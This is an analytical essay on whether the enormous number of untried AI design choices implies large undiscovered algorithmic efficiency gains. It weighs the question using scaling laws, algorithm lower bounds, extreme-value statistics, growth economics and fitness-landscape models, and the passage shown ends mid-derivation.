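# Does the size of AI's design space imply large undiscovered algorithmic gains?

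## What is the argument, and what would count as an algorithmic gain?

Building an AI system involves dozens of choices, such as how to arrange its network, which text to train it on, and how strongly to correct it after each error. These choices can be combined in an astronomical number of ways, and developers have tried very few of them. Some people infer that designs far better than today's must exist, and that a large research effort, especially one run by AI systems, would find them quickly. On that view, AI could improve enormously without additional chips.

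The inference matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while hardware stays fixed. Such an explosion needs a large stock of undiscovered improvements, and the number of untried designs seems to be a reason to expect that stock to exist. The phrase "better designs are out there" combines three claims: that the designs exist, that somebody can find them with the resources available, and that they still help in the largest models. Better designs could exist but take too many resources to find, and even those that are easy to find might not help at scale.

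### The choices that define a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It uses a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections. Developers decide almost everything else. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training such models, warns that published research shows only what worked and makes each decision look obvious in hindsight. Developers have therefore tried more designs than the literature records, but still very few compared with the number possible.

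| Area | What the developer decides | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the network combines information | Transformer or LSTM; SwiGLU or GeLU activation function; rotary or sinusoidal position codes |
| Optimizer | The rule that turns errors into corrections | AdamW or SGD |
| Schedule | How the size of the corrections changes during training | Cosine, linear or inverse-square-root decay |
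| Data | Which text to use, and how much of it per parameter | Raw or filtered web text |
| Objective | What the model has to predict | The next token, or words missing from the middle of a passage |
| Post-training | What to add after the main training run | Examples of instructions and answers; practice with tools |

The design space is the set of all combinations of these choices, and each choice is one dimension of it. Each added dimension multiplies the number of possible designs. Twenty choices with two options each give 2^20 designs, about a million, and two hundred give about 10^60. If anything, these counts are too low, because many real dimensions have more than two settings. The learning rate, for example, which controls the size of each correction, can take any positive value.

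Separate gains do not reliably multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on a small model, changing its components one at a time, and then changed them together. They compared a modern transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with an LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in training computation, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. They attribute the gap to how components fit together. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping the engine alone exaggerates how much engines have contributed to better cars.

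### Measuring a gain

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter per training token. The model Chinchilla (Hoffmann et al., 2022) has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). By this approximation, its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Loss is a model's average prediction error, so lower is better. Validation loss is the same quantity on text that the developers kept out of training. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, and through them from computation. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to more than 400 models:

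L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) and other work call the constant 1.69 the irreducible loss. This is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94.

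In Gundlach and colleagues' derivation, the computation needed to reach a loss L is roughly 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5, if developers split it between parameters and data in the best way. Because the exponent is large, halving the distance to the floor of 1.69 takes about 90 times the computation, so a small drop in loss is equivalent to a large increase in computation.

This relation lets researchers express an improvement in units of computation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain as the training computation the unimproved method would need to match the improved method's performance, divided by the computation the improved method used. Suppose the usual recipe reaches a loss of 2.19 with 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and a new optimizer reaches 2.11 with the same amount. By the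 formula above, the usual recipe would need about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to reach 2.11. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 3, even though the loss fell by less than 4%.

An algorithmic gain is an improvement in what a fixed amount of computation achieves. Faster chips do not count, and on a strict FLOP measure neither does a method such as FlashAttention, which saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged. Post-training methods do count, though they can make each answer more expensive to produce. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a second model rates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submits the best. On one benchmark, this was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. They also caution that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks, whereas extra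 training computation usually helps across many.

Analysts can seldom run such clean comparisons for past progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that they usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in computation does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth as a residual. The residual therefore also includes any measurement errors.

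A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes more computation to reach. They therefore treat the gain as a function of computation, and call an improvement scale-dependent when its gain varies with computation. A single figure, such as the disputed claim of a 1,000-fold gain since 2017, means little without a stated scale.

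Headroom is the distance between the best current design and the best possible one, whether or not anyone can find that design. Here, it depends on how little computation the best possible design would need to reach a given loss. We cannot infer that amount from the irreducible loss, which limits how well any model can predict text.

### The argument and its sources

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

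1. The design space of AI systems is vast.
2. Developers have tried only a tiny part of it.
3. So designs much better than the current best exist.
4. So researchers, particularly automated ones, can find them soon.
5. So these designs will improve the largest models.

No canonical statement of this argument appears to exist, so the list above is a reconstruction from fragments, and some of the clearest come from critics. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong (online by 14 November 2011), attributes to its opponents the view that "mind-design space must be large" if evolution could stumble on general intelligence. On this view, evolution took the first workable design and left more efficient ones within easy reach. The post accepts this but disputes how much better intelligent search is than evolution. In the comments on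 another copy, titled *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, one reader recalls somebody claiming that a powerful enough intelligence "could search all of design space" and would not need luck. This is the boldest version of the step from "exists" to "can be found", but the reader could not find its source.

Two later LessWrong posts by a contributor writing as lsusr base their case for better algorithms on the human brain rather than the number of untried designs, so the case would be just as strong if the design space were small. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, published no later than 10 October 2021, predicts that far better learning algorithms will run on ordinary computers within about a decade of their mathematics becoming public. (When a commenter objected to the title, lsusr agreed that "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" described the idea better.)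 *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, published a week later, considers data, hardware and the difficulty of writing software as possible limits on AI, dismisses each, and concludes that what is missing is a theory of how mammalian brains work.

### Where size stops helping

The first two steps are true, but they are weak evidence that large gains remain. A machine that had tested a billion designs every second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10^26, a negligible share of 10^60. The untried share will stay near 100% however many designs people test, and it would be just as high if the present design were already the best possible. The count is also easy to inflate. Gundlach and colleagues found differences of less than 5% in training efficiency between three common learning-rate schedules. Adding ten more two-way choices to the schedule would multiply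 the number of designs by about a thousand but might add almost nothing of value. A more useful number is the effective dimension, which is the number of choices that materially affect performance.

Whether a mostly untried design space contains much better designs depends on how quality varies across it. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the power of a mind as its ability to "hit small targets in a large search space". He asks the reader to imagine shuffling the parts of a car at random. Almost no arrangement would travel at all, let alone as well as the original. A vast design space can likewise consist mostly of designs that do not work, so its size alone does not show how good the best ones are.

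Better evidence for the existence claim comes from building and testing alternatives. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (2025) reports a search across convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids that found new architectures better than the leading hand-made ones. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that replacing a few mathematical functions inside a standard transformer can substantially improve training speed and other measures. Results like these show some room for improvement by finding particular designs, without relying on the size of the space.

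Finding good designs also requires a space in which they give some clue to the location of better ones. Donald Hobson made this point in a comment on lsusr's second post. Another commenter, Quintin Pope, had proposed linking human brains through computer interfaces and using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to coordinate them. Hobson granted that there is "almost certainly something superintelligent in that design space", but saw no obvious reason why finding it should be much easier than finding a superintelligence among all possible computer programs. Pope replied that brains already contain general-purpose machinery, so learning to connect to it should be easier than building such machinery from nothing. He may be right that brains are a good starting point, but a larger design space does not make that more likely.

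Yudkowsky's essay assumes structure of this kind when it describes evolution and human invention as leaping between islands, where "good islands tend to be adjacent to even better islands". But his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out a case for an "intelligence fizzle", in which search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy discoveries run out early. Returns would then grow only with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in research would produce the same amount of progress. He favours the opposite outcome, but his grounds are the pace of human evolution and an AI's ability to reinvest its gains in itself. The same premise about size can therefore be used to argue for either fast or slow progress.

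Whether gains can be found soon also depends on how much computation the search takes. Before choosing grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory when a model runs, for *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face tested it on a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, one such run takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Testing every combination of just 20 two-way choices at that size would take as much computation as training Chinchilla about 3,200 times. Researchers instead change a few things at a time and trust that the results will combine, which again assumes that the space has structure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that automated researchers will outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude, but also that returns will diminish as people make the easiest improvements first.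 The number of possible designs does not determine how these two effects balance.

A discovery made on small models helps the largest ones only if its compute-equivalent gain persists at scale. Hugging Face says that every big model starts with a small ablation. But small tests can mislead in both directions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* concedes that the effects of different architectures may vanish with more data. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, conversely, some methods may hurt small models but help large ones, and a search that tested only small models would discard them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a reply on the optimists' behalf. Past improvements may have favoured large scales because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods and find ones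 that make better use of smaller training runs.

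## Does a larger space of designs contain a better best design?

Adding designs to a space while keeping the old ones cannot make the best design worse, but it may not improve it either. A vast, mostly untried design space is therefore not enough to show that much better designs exist. For example, there are infinitely many possible programs for both sorting a list and multiplying matrices. The standard sorting methods are close to the best possible, while the obvious method for multiplying matrices turned out to be far from it.

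### Sorting and matrix multiplication

A comparison sort orders a list by repeatedly comparing two items to see which is larger. There are infinitely many such programs, because a programmer can always add a pointless step, but none is guaranteed to sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons.

The proof is a counting argument. Ten different items can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement, so the program has to distinguish all the orders. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Twenty-one comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152, which is too few, so the worst case takes at least 22. For n items, the worst case takes at least log2(n!) comparisons, rounded up.

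Known methods come very close to this limit. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) explains that the Ford–Johnson algorithm of 1959 meets it exactly for lists of up to 11 items, so no method can guarantee to sort ten items in fewer comparisons. The true minimum is sometimes slightly above the limit. For 16 items the limit is 45 comparisons, but Stober and Weiß showed by exhaustive computer search that 46 are necessary. Merge sort, a textbook method, exceeds the limit by roughly half a comparison per item. For a million items the limit is about 18.5 million comparisons, so even a perfect comparison sort would use less than 3% fewer comparisons than merge sort.

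The proof covers only programs that sort by comparing. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what such proofs imply for AI, points out that programs can sort numbers faster by other means. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how many candidates got each mark and write the marks out in order, without comparing any two of them. This improvement comes from allowing a new kind of operation, and adding more comparison sorts to the design space could not have produced it.

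Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network. The schoolbook method takes n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n grids, which is eight for two 2-by-2 grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. The reduction compounds on larger grids, because a program can treat a large grid as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller grids and split those the same way. For 1,024-by-1,024 grids, ten rounds of this take 7^10 multiplications, about 282 million, compared with 8^10, about 1.07 billion, though Strassen's method needs more additions. The number of multiplications therefore grows as about n^2.81 instead of n^3.

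*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) recounts that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached an exponent of 2.3755 by 1990. Over more than three decades, refinements of their method improved only the third decimal place, ending at the 2.371177 reported in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers had proved that a broad version of the method could not get below 2.3078. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 2.25. Li traces the advance to one new technique. Applying it once to a structure that Strassen had studied in 1987 lowers the bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is lower than any bound the older method had achieved.

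So three decades of gains were tiny because the method was limited, even though much better algorithms existed. A slowdown in AI research would likewise be weak evidence that little room for improvement remains. OpenAI's proof is also an unusually clear example of the difference between existence and discovery, because it showed that the better algorithms exist without constructing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later gave an explicit one.

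Researchers disagree about how much lower the exponent can go. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone contains n^2 numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that the ingredients of the new proof cannot take it below 2.25, but this too is a limit on a method. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a preprint of 24 November in which OpenAI claims that no algorithm can do better than 2.25, and a conflicting claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the true exponent is 2. Independent confirmation of OpenAI's claim was still pending in early December, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

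None of this makes today's AI systems faster. An exponent describes how work grows as the grids become very large, and it leaves out constant factors. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a simpler method with a worse exponent is often faster at practical sizes. A better algorithm can therefore exist, and even be known, without being useful for the job at hand.

### The best of many independent designs

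Few design problems allow proofs like these. A rougher approach is to treat the quality of each design as a random draw and ask how good the best of N draws will be. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that, for any continuous distribution of quality, the best of N independent draws has roughly the quality that only one draw in N would exceed. So after a million tests, the next design has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting a record.

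How much the best of N designs improves as N grows depends on the tail of the quality distribution, or how quickly exceptional designs become rare. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the share of designs better than x times the average is e^(−x). Setting that share equal to 1/N gives x = ln N, so the best design is about ln N times as good as the average. The same method works for other distributions. For a normal distribution, the share more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the best design is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For a power law, the share better than x falls as x^(−β), so the best design's quality grows as N^(1/β).

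The table compares a space of 20 two-way choices with one of 200. The larger space has about 1.5 × 10^54 times as many designs.

| Distribution of quality | Best of N designs, roughly | N = 2^20 | N = 2^200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/N | within 10^−6 of 1 | within 10^−60 of 1 |
| Normal | √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean | 5.3 | 16.7 |
| Exponential | ln N times the mean | 14 | 139 |
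| Lognormal (logarithm normal, with standard deviation 1) | e^√(2 ln N) times the median | 190 | 17 million |
| Power law with β = 2 | √N times the minimum | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

(The formula for the normal distribution is only a leading term and slightly too high. More exact values are 4.8 and 16.4.)

The same increase in size can leave the best design unchanged or improve it by a factor of three, ten or 10^27, depending on the tail of the distribution. Even with a power law, the gain depends on β. When β = 10, the best design is 4 times the minimum in the smaller space and about a million times the minimum in the larger one. Anyone who infers large headroom from the number of designs is making an assumption about the tail, usually without stating it.

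A ceiling on quality does not prove the sceptics right either. If quality is uniformly distributed, one design in ten lies within 10% of the ceiling, so a million designs are enough to get very close to it. If only one in 10^30 lay within 10%, a space of a million designs would almost certainly contain none, and the larger space would contain about 10^30 of them.

Testing a million designs at random reveals almost nothing about designs rarer than one in a million, and the best design in the larger space is rarer than one in 10^60. Two distributions of performance can agree closely over everything researchers have tested and still differ enormously among designs that rare. An estimate of the best possible design therefore has to come from a theory of why some designs work better than others, or from a proof like those that exist for sorting.

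How heavy the tail of the distribution is also depends on the unit of measurement. Loss cannot fall below a certain floor, so design quality measured by loss has a limit. But each halving of the distance to that floor is equivalent to multiplying the training computation by a large factor. If designs came ever closer to the floor, their compute-equivalent gains would grow without limit, so a distribution that is bounded in loss could have a very heavy tail in computation. A claim about the tail therefore means little without a stated unit.

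### When designs share their parts

AI designs are not independent draws, since two designs that differ only in their learning-rate schedule will usually perform alike. A more realistic model describes a design's performance in terms of what each design choice contributes.

Suppose 50 separate choices each offer a 5% gain in training efficiency, and the gains multiply. Together they give 1.05^50, or about 11.5x. With 200 such choices the total would be about 17,000x. On these assumptions, extra dimensions greatly improve the best design without a lucky draw from the tail. This is probably the most favourable version of the existence claim, but it depends on how many choices matter and how well they combine, not on the number of designs.

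Gains often overlap, because several changes may remove the same inefficiency. Two ways of filtering duplicate passages out of the training data might each save 5% alone, but after the first filter the second has little left to remove. If all 50 choices reduced the same inefficiency, and eliminating it gave a 20% gain, the total would be 1.2x. Even partial overlap greatly limits the total. If the first improvement gave a 5% gain and each later one added 90% as much as the one before it, on a logarithmic scale, fifty improvements would give about 1.6x, and an unlimited number would add almost nothing more.

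In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, the combined gain was about two-thirds as large, on a logarithmic scale, as expected from the separate gains. If the 50 choices overlapped to the same degree, 11.5x would shrink to about 5x. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere, and interactions can also increase the combined gain. Two changes that do harm separately may help together, and developers who test one change at a time would miss such pairs.

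Counting designs can mislead because irrelevant choices enlarge a space without improving its best design. Suppose 20 binary choices affect performance, and we add 180 that don't, such as the names of variables in the code. The space grows from 2^20 designs to 2^200, but only because each original design now appears in 2^180 versions that perform identically. The formula for independent normal draws would wrongly predict that the best design rises from 5.3 to 16.7 standard deviations, because the copies are not independent draws. Similarly, there are infinitely many sorting programs with pointless extra steps, but none of them beats the 22 comparisons.

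### Combinations in theories of economic growth

Economists have faced a version of the same question, since many inventions combine earlier ones. Jones builds on two lines of work from the 1990s. Paul Romer observed that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Martin Weitzman then built a model of growth in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. In his model, the combinations multiply so fast that growth is limited only by people's capacity to process them, so the number of combinations has almost no effect on the growth rate.

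Samuel Kortum modelled research as random draws from a distribution of ideas, with the economy using only the best idea found so far. In his model, productivity grows exponentially only if the number of draws grows exponentially and the distribution has a power-law tail. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws would raise productivity by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

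Jones combines the two. An economy with N ingredients, each of which can be in or out of a recipe, has 2^N possible recipes. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to ln(2^N), or about 0.69N. Productivity then grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients, so steady growth no longer requires a power law. A normal distribution also gives steady growth, but at half the rate. A distribution with a still thinner tail, such as the Gompertz, gives only linear growth, while a lognormal distribution gives accelerating growth.

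This gives optimists about AI some support, because it shows that combination can sustain exponential progress even when outstanding designs are very rare. But the best design improves much more slowly than the number of designs grows. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but, with an exponential tail, only doubles the productivity of the best one. Progress continues in Jones's model because researchers keep adding new ingredients, without which they would eventually run out of new recipes.

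Jones tests the model against patents. With a power-law tail, each record is a large improvement, so a constant number of new ideas per year can sustain growth. Steady growth with a thin tail needs more and more records, because each is a small improvement. The United States granted its inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but by 2019 it was granting 390,000 a year, about half of them to foreign inventors. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. Jones reads this as support for thin tails, but acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. If AI research resembles the wider economy in this respect, large gains would build up over a long time from many small ones.

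The model also assumes much of what the argument about AI needs to establish. Its theorem on steady growth requires a distribution with no upper limit. The model treats recipes as independent draws, and Jones leaves for later work the case where recipes have similar quality because they share ingredients. It also assumes that researchers evaluate all 2^N recipes. Jones recalls that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing Romer's calculations, asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". He answers that researchers can dismiss such recipes almost at once, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. That may be true of skilled researchers, but it makes progress depend on research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run) and on how hard it is to find the good designs.

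### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Sceptics sometimes claim that mathematics limits what better algorithms can achieve. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued this from the no-free-lunch theorem in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He summarised the theorem as meaning that no problem-solving algorithm can "outperform random chance across all possible problems".

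The important words are "all possible problems". Imagine that every design is either good or bad, and that every pattern of good and bad designs is equally likely. However many designs a researcher has tested, the next one still has an even chance of being good, so earlier results don't help the researcher choose it. Averaged over all these patterns, every search method that never retests a design does only as well as picking untested designs at random.

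The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts the theorem but denies that it limits AI, because the problems people face are not a random sample of all possible problems. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and its use against AI "not a promising sign". This reply seems right, since predicting human text is a single problem full of regularities, and the theorem does not limit how good the best design for it can be. The theorem does count against the most optimistic views, however, because no search method, however intelligent, can be relied on to find good designs in every space. A belief that automated researchers will succeed therefore has to rest on some regularity in how AI designs vary.

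An example in MIRI's reply also shows how headroom depends on the problem. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a coin's chance of landing heads as roughly the share of past flips that were heads. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate soon approaches 73%, and a program given that figure from the start would do only slightly better. Over 1,000 flips with 730 heads, its total prediction error would be about 841 bits, against 846 for Laplace's rule, so the headroom is less than 1%. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule keeps giving each side about an even chance, while a program that detects the pattern soon makes almost no errors. The same programs are available in both cases, so their number cannot explain why the headroom is so much larger in the second.

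## Does having more dimensions make improvements easier to find?

Extra dimensions do not by themselves make improvements easier to find. They don't help a developer who tests designs at random, and they make a random change to a good design less likely to improve it. The difficulty of a search depends much more on how strongly the design choices interact and on whether researchers can tell which changes are promising.

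### Random trials

If quality is normally distributed, the best design is about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean in the space of 20 two-way choices and about 16.4 in the space of 200. But a developer who tests 10,000 random designs can expect the best to be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean in either space.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025) explain in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* that if a single random trial reaches a given score with probability F, at least one of k trials reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − F)^k. The size of the space does not appear in this formula.

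Increasing the number of tests from 10,000 to a million would raise the expected best only from 3.85 to about 4.9 standard deviations. If each test were the size of the test runs that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, 10,000 tests would take about 30 times as much computation as training Chinchilla, and a million would take about 3,000 times as much. Random trials will therefore not find the design at 16.4 standard deviations, even though it exists.

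This comparison also assumes that the added choices leave the distribution of quality unchanged, but they could easily make it worse. Suppose 20 of the new choices each have two options, one of which ruins training. Only about one random design in a million would avoid all 20 bad options, so 10,000 trials would probably not find any design that works.

### When only a few choices matter

Random trials have a better chance of finding improvements when most choices hardly affect performance. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random trials with grid search for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. Grid search tests every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. Random trials found models at least as good in a small fraction of the computation time.

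This is because most hyperparameters matter little. A grid with three values for each of six hyperparameters takes 3^6 = 729 runs. If only the learning rate matters, the grid tests just three learning rates, 243 times each, while 729 random trials would test 729 different ones. Bergstra and Bengio found that different hyperparameters matter on different data sets, so developers can't ignore the unimportant ones from the start.

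Lourie and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They argue that loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from the best settings when that distance is small. If m is the effective number of hyperparameters, the share of random trials whose loss is within some small gap of the best possible is proportional to gap^(m/2). Halving the gap therefore takes about 2^(m/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many when m = 2, 32 times when m = 10, and about a thousand times when m = 20. Hyperparameters that have no effect do not count towards m, so adding them does not change the number of trials needed.

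They tested the theory with 1,024 training runs in each of three settings: training a small language model, adapting a language model to a new task, and training an image classifier. Each search covered between five and eight hyperparameters. With an allowance for random variation between runs, the predicted pattern closely matched the best 34% to 57% of results, depending on the setting.

A theory like this can help estimate the best possible design, but only within the ranges researchers chose to search. Tuning an LSTM's learning rate would not have shown how well a transformer performs.

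A low effective dimension makes search easier, but it also weakens the argument that a large design space implies large gains. The 17,000x total from 200 separate 5% gains would shrink to 1.6x if only ten of the choices mattered. A few choices could still produce large gains, as the move from the LSTM to the transformer did, but the evidence for that has to come from those particular choices. It is inconsistent to use the full number of dimensions to argue that the gains are large and the small effective number to argue that they are easy to find.

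### Blind changes to a good design

Developers usually start with a good design and look for changes that improve it. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher studied a similar problem in evolution, asking how often a random mutation helps an organism that is already fairly well adapted.

*Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives a modern account of Fisher's answer. The model represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. The closer an organism is to a single optimum point, the fitter it is. A mutation moves the organism a fixed distance in a random direction.

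Let n be the number of dimensions, z the distance to the optimum and r the size of the step. A step helps only if it points closely enough towards the optimum. By the cosine rule, the cosine of the angle between the step and the direct route must be greater than r/2z. With many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the direct route, and the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that a step helps is therefore about

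1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this to a step one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum. Its last column gives the approximate number of trials needed to halve that distance if every step has the most efficient size and the organism keeps every improvement.

| Dimensions | Chance that a step with r/z = 0.2 helps | Trials to halve the distance, with the best step size |
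|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 34 |
| 100 | 16% | 340 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 3,400 |

Smaller steps are more likely to help. Hwang and colleagues explain that, when n is large, a step needs to be smaller than about z/√n to have an appreciable chance of helping. But smaller steps also achieve less, so even the best step size takes about 3.4 trials per dimension to halve the distance. This agrees with what the biologist Allen Orr called the "cost of complexity". According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019), Orr found that the rate of adaptation in Fisher's model falls at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

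That increase in trials is small compared with the growth of the space itself. If a searcher samples the whole space at random in 100 dimensions, halving the distance to the peak takes 2^100 times as many trials, or about 10^30 times. Searching by small steps takes only about 340 trials in total, because each step starts from the best point so far. This depends on the model's assumption that there is a single peak, with a route of steady improvement from every point.

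The same formula implies that good designs are harder to improve. In 100 dimensions, a step of a given size that has a 16% chance of helping has only a 2% chance once the design is half as far from the optimum. Smaller steps would restore the odds, but small improvements are hard to detect. Similarly, populations often lose small beneficial mutations by chance, so the geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

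In AI research, the obstacle to finding improvements is random variation between training runs. Lourie and colleagues trained an image classifier 128 times with each of several sets of hyperparameters. For good settings, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. A developer would need about 46 runs of each of two designs to detect a true difference of 0.05 points between them at two standard errors.

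Fisher's model fits AI research best when a change has many unpredictable side effects. A new optimizer, for example, may alter the best learning rate, the stability of training and the memory required. The model fits badly when developers can adjust one setting without disturbing the rest. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) analyses a version in which each mutation changes only one element. In such a model, a small enough change to a setting that isn't yet optimal has an even chance of helping, however many other dimensions there are. Nichol and colleagues likewise report that complexity hinders adaptation less when each mutation affects only some of an organism's traits.

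Unlike mutation, research can also build on failures. If raising the learning rate makes a model worse, researchers can try lowering it. The 0.08% figure assumes that researchers change everything at once and understand nothing, so it greatly underestimates how often their ideas work.

### Parts that depend on each other

In Fisher's original model, some small change always improves a design that isn't yet optimal. Real designs can reach a local optimum, which no small change improves. This can happen even with one dimension. Suppose a setting is 10 units too low, and developers have two fixes, which raise it by 6 and by 9 units. If they adopt the 6-unit fix first, the setting is still 4 units too low. Adding the 9-unit fix would then make it 5 units too high, and removing the 6-unit fix would make it 10 units too low again. Neither change helps, although the 9-unit fix alone would have left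 the setting only 1 unit too low.

Hwang and colleagues studied this effect by giving Fisher's model a fixed list of mutations, each either present or absent. They found that the average number of local optima grows exponentially with the length of the list, even for an organism with a single trait.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets a modeller adjust such conflicts. A design has N parts, each with two options, and its quality is the average of the parts' contributions. Each part's contribution depends on its own option and those of K other parts. The modeller draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of these K + 1 options.

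When K = 0, no part affects any other, so developers can find the best design by testing each part separately and keeping the better option. With 200 parts, they would need only 201 runs, although there are about 10^60 possible designs. If random variation did not obscure the results, 201 runs the size of the SmolLM3 tests would take about 60% of the computation used to train Chinchilla.

When K = N − 1, every part affects every other, so changing one part redraws all the contributions. A design then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating all N of its neighbours, which makes it a local optimum. With 20 parts, there are about 50,000 local optima on average. Their average quality is about 0.62, while the best design has a quality of about 0.8. With 200 parts, the best is still about 0.8, but the average local optimum falls to about 0.56, not far above the 0.5 of a random design. Step-by-step improvement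 therefore usually ends at a worse design when there are more dimensions, even though the best design is about as good.

Most real systems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the 200 choices form separate groups, and choices interact only within their group. If developers test every combination in one group at a time, groups of five require 40 × 2^5 = 1,280 runs. Groups of 20 require 10 × 2^20, or about ten million. Both cases have the same number of dimensions and designs, but the second requires about 8,000 times as many runs.

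Nichol and colleagues describe evidence of such interactions in biology. In one experiment, researchers measured the antibiotic resistance of *E. coli* with every combination of five mutations in one gene. The bacteria can acquire the five mutations in 120 different orders, but only 18 of those orders improve resistance at every step. A developer who keeps a change only if it helps immediately would face the same restriction. Gundlach and colleagues' tests showed that components of AI systems also interact, but not how many other components a typical change affects, which matters most for how much effort further search would take.

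### How interactions slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives a formula for this effect. It models a technology with n components, each with a cost. A change to one component affects d components, including itself. At each attempt, an innovator picks a component at random, draws new costs for all d affected components, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

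A design with only one component shows why progress slows. Suppose each attempt draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.5, half of all attempts improve on it. If it is 0.01, only one in a hundred does. Each success halves the cost on average, and therefore makes the next success half as likely. The economist John Muth showed that the expected cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t).

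When a change affects d components together, several new costs have to be low at the same time. Halving the current cost then makes an improvement about 2^d times rarer. McNerney and colleagues' general result is

c(t) = c(0) × (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd))

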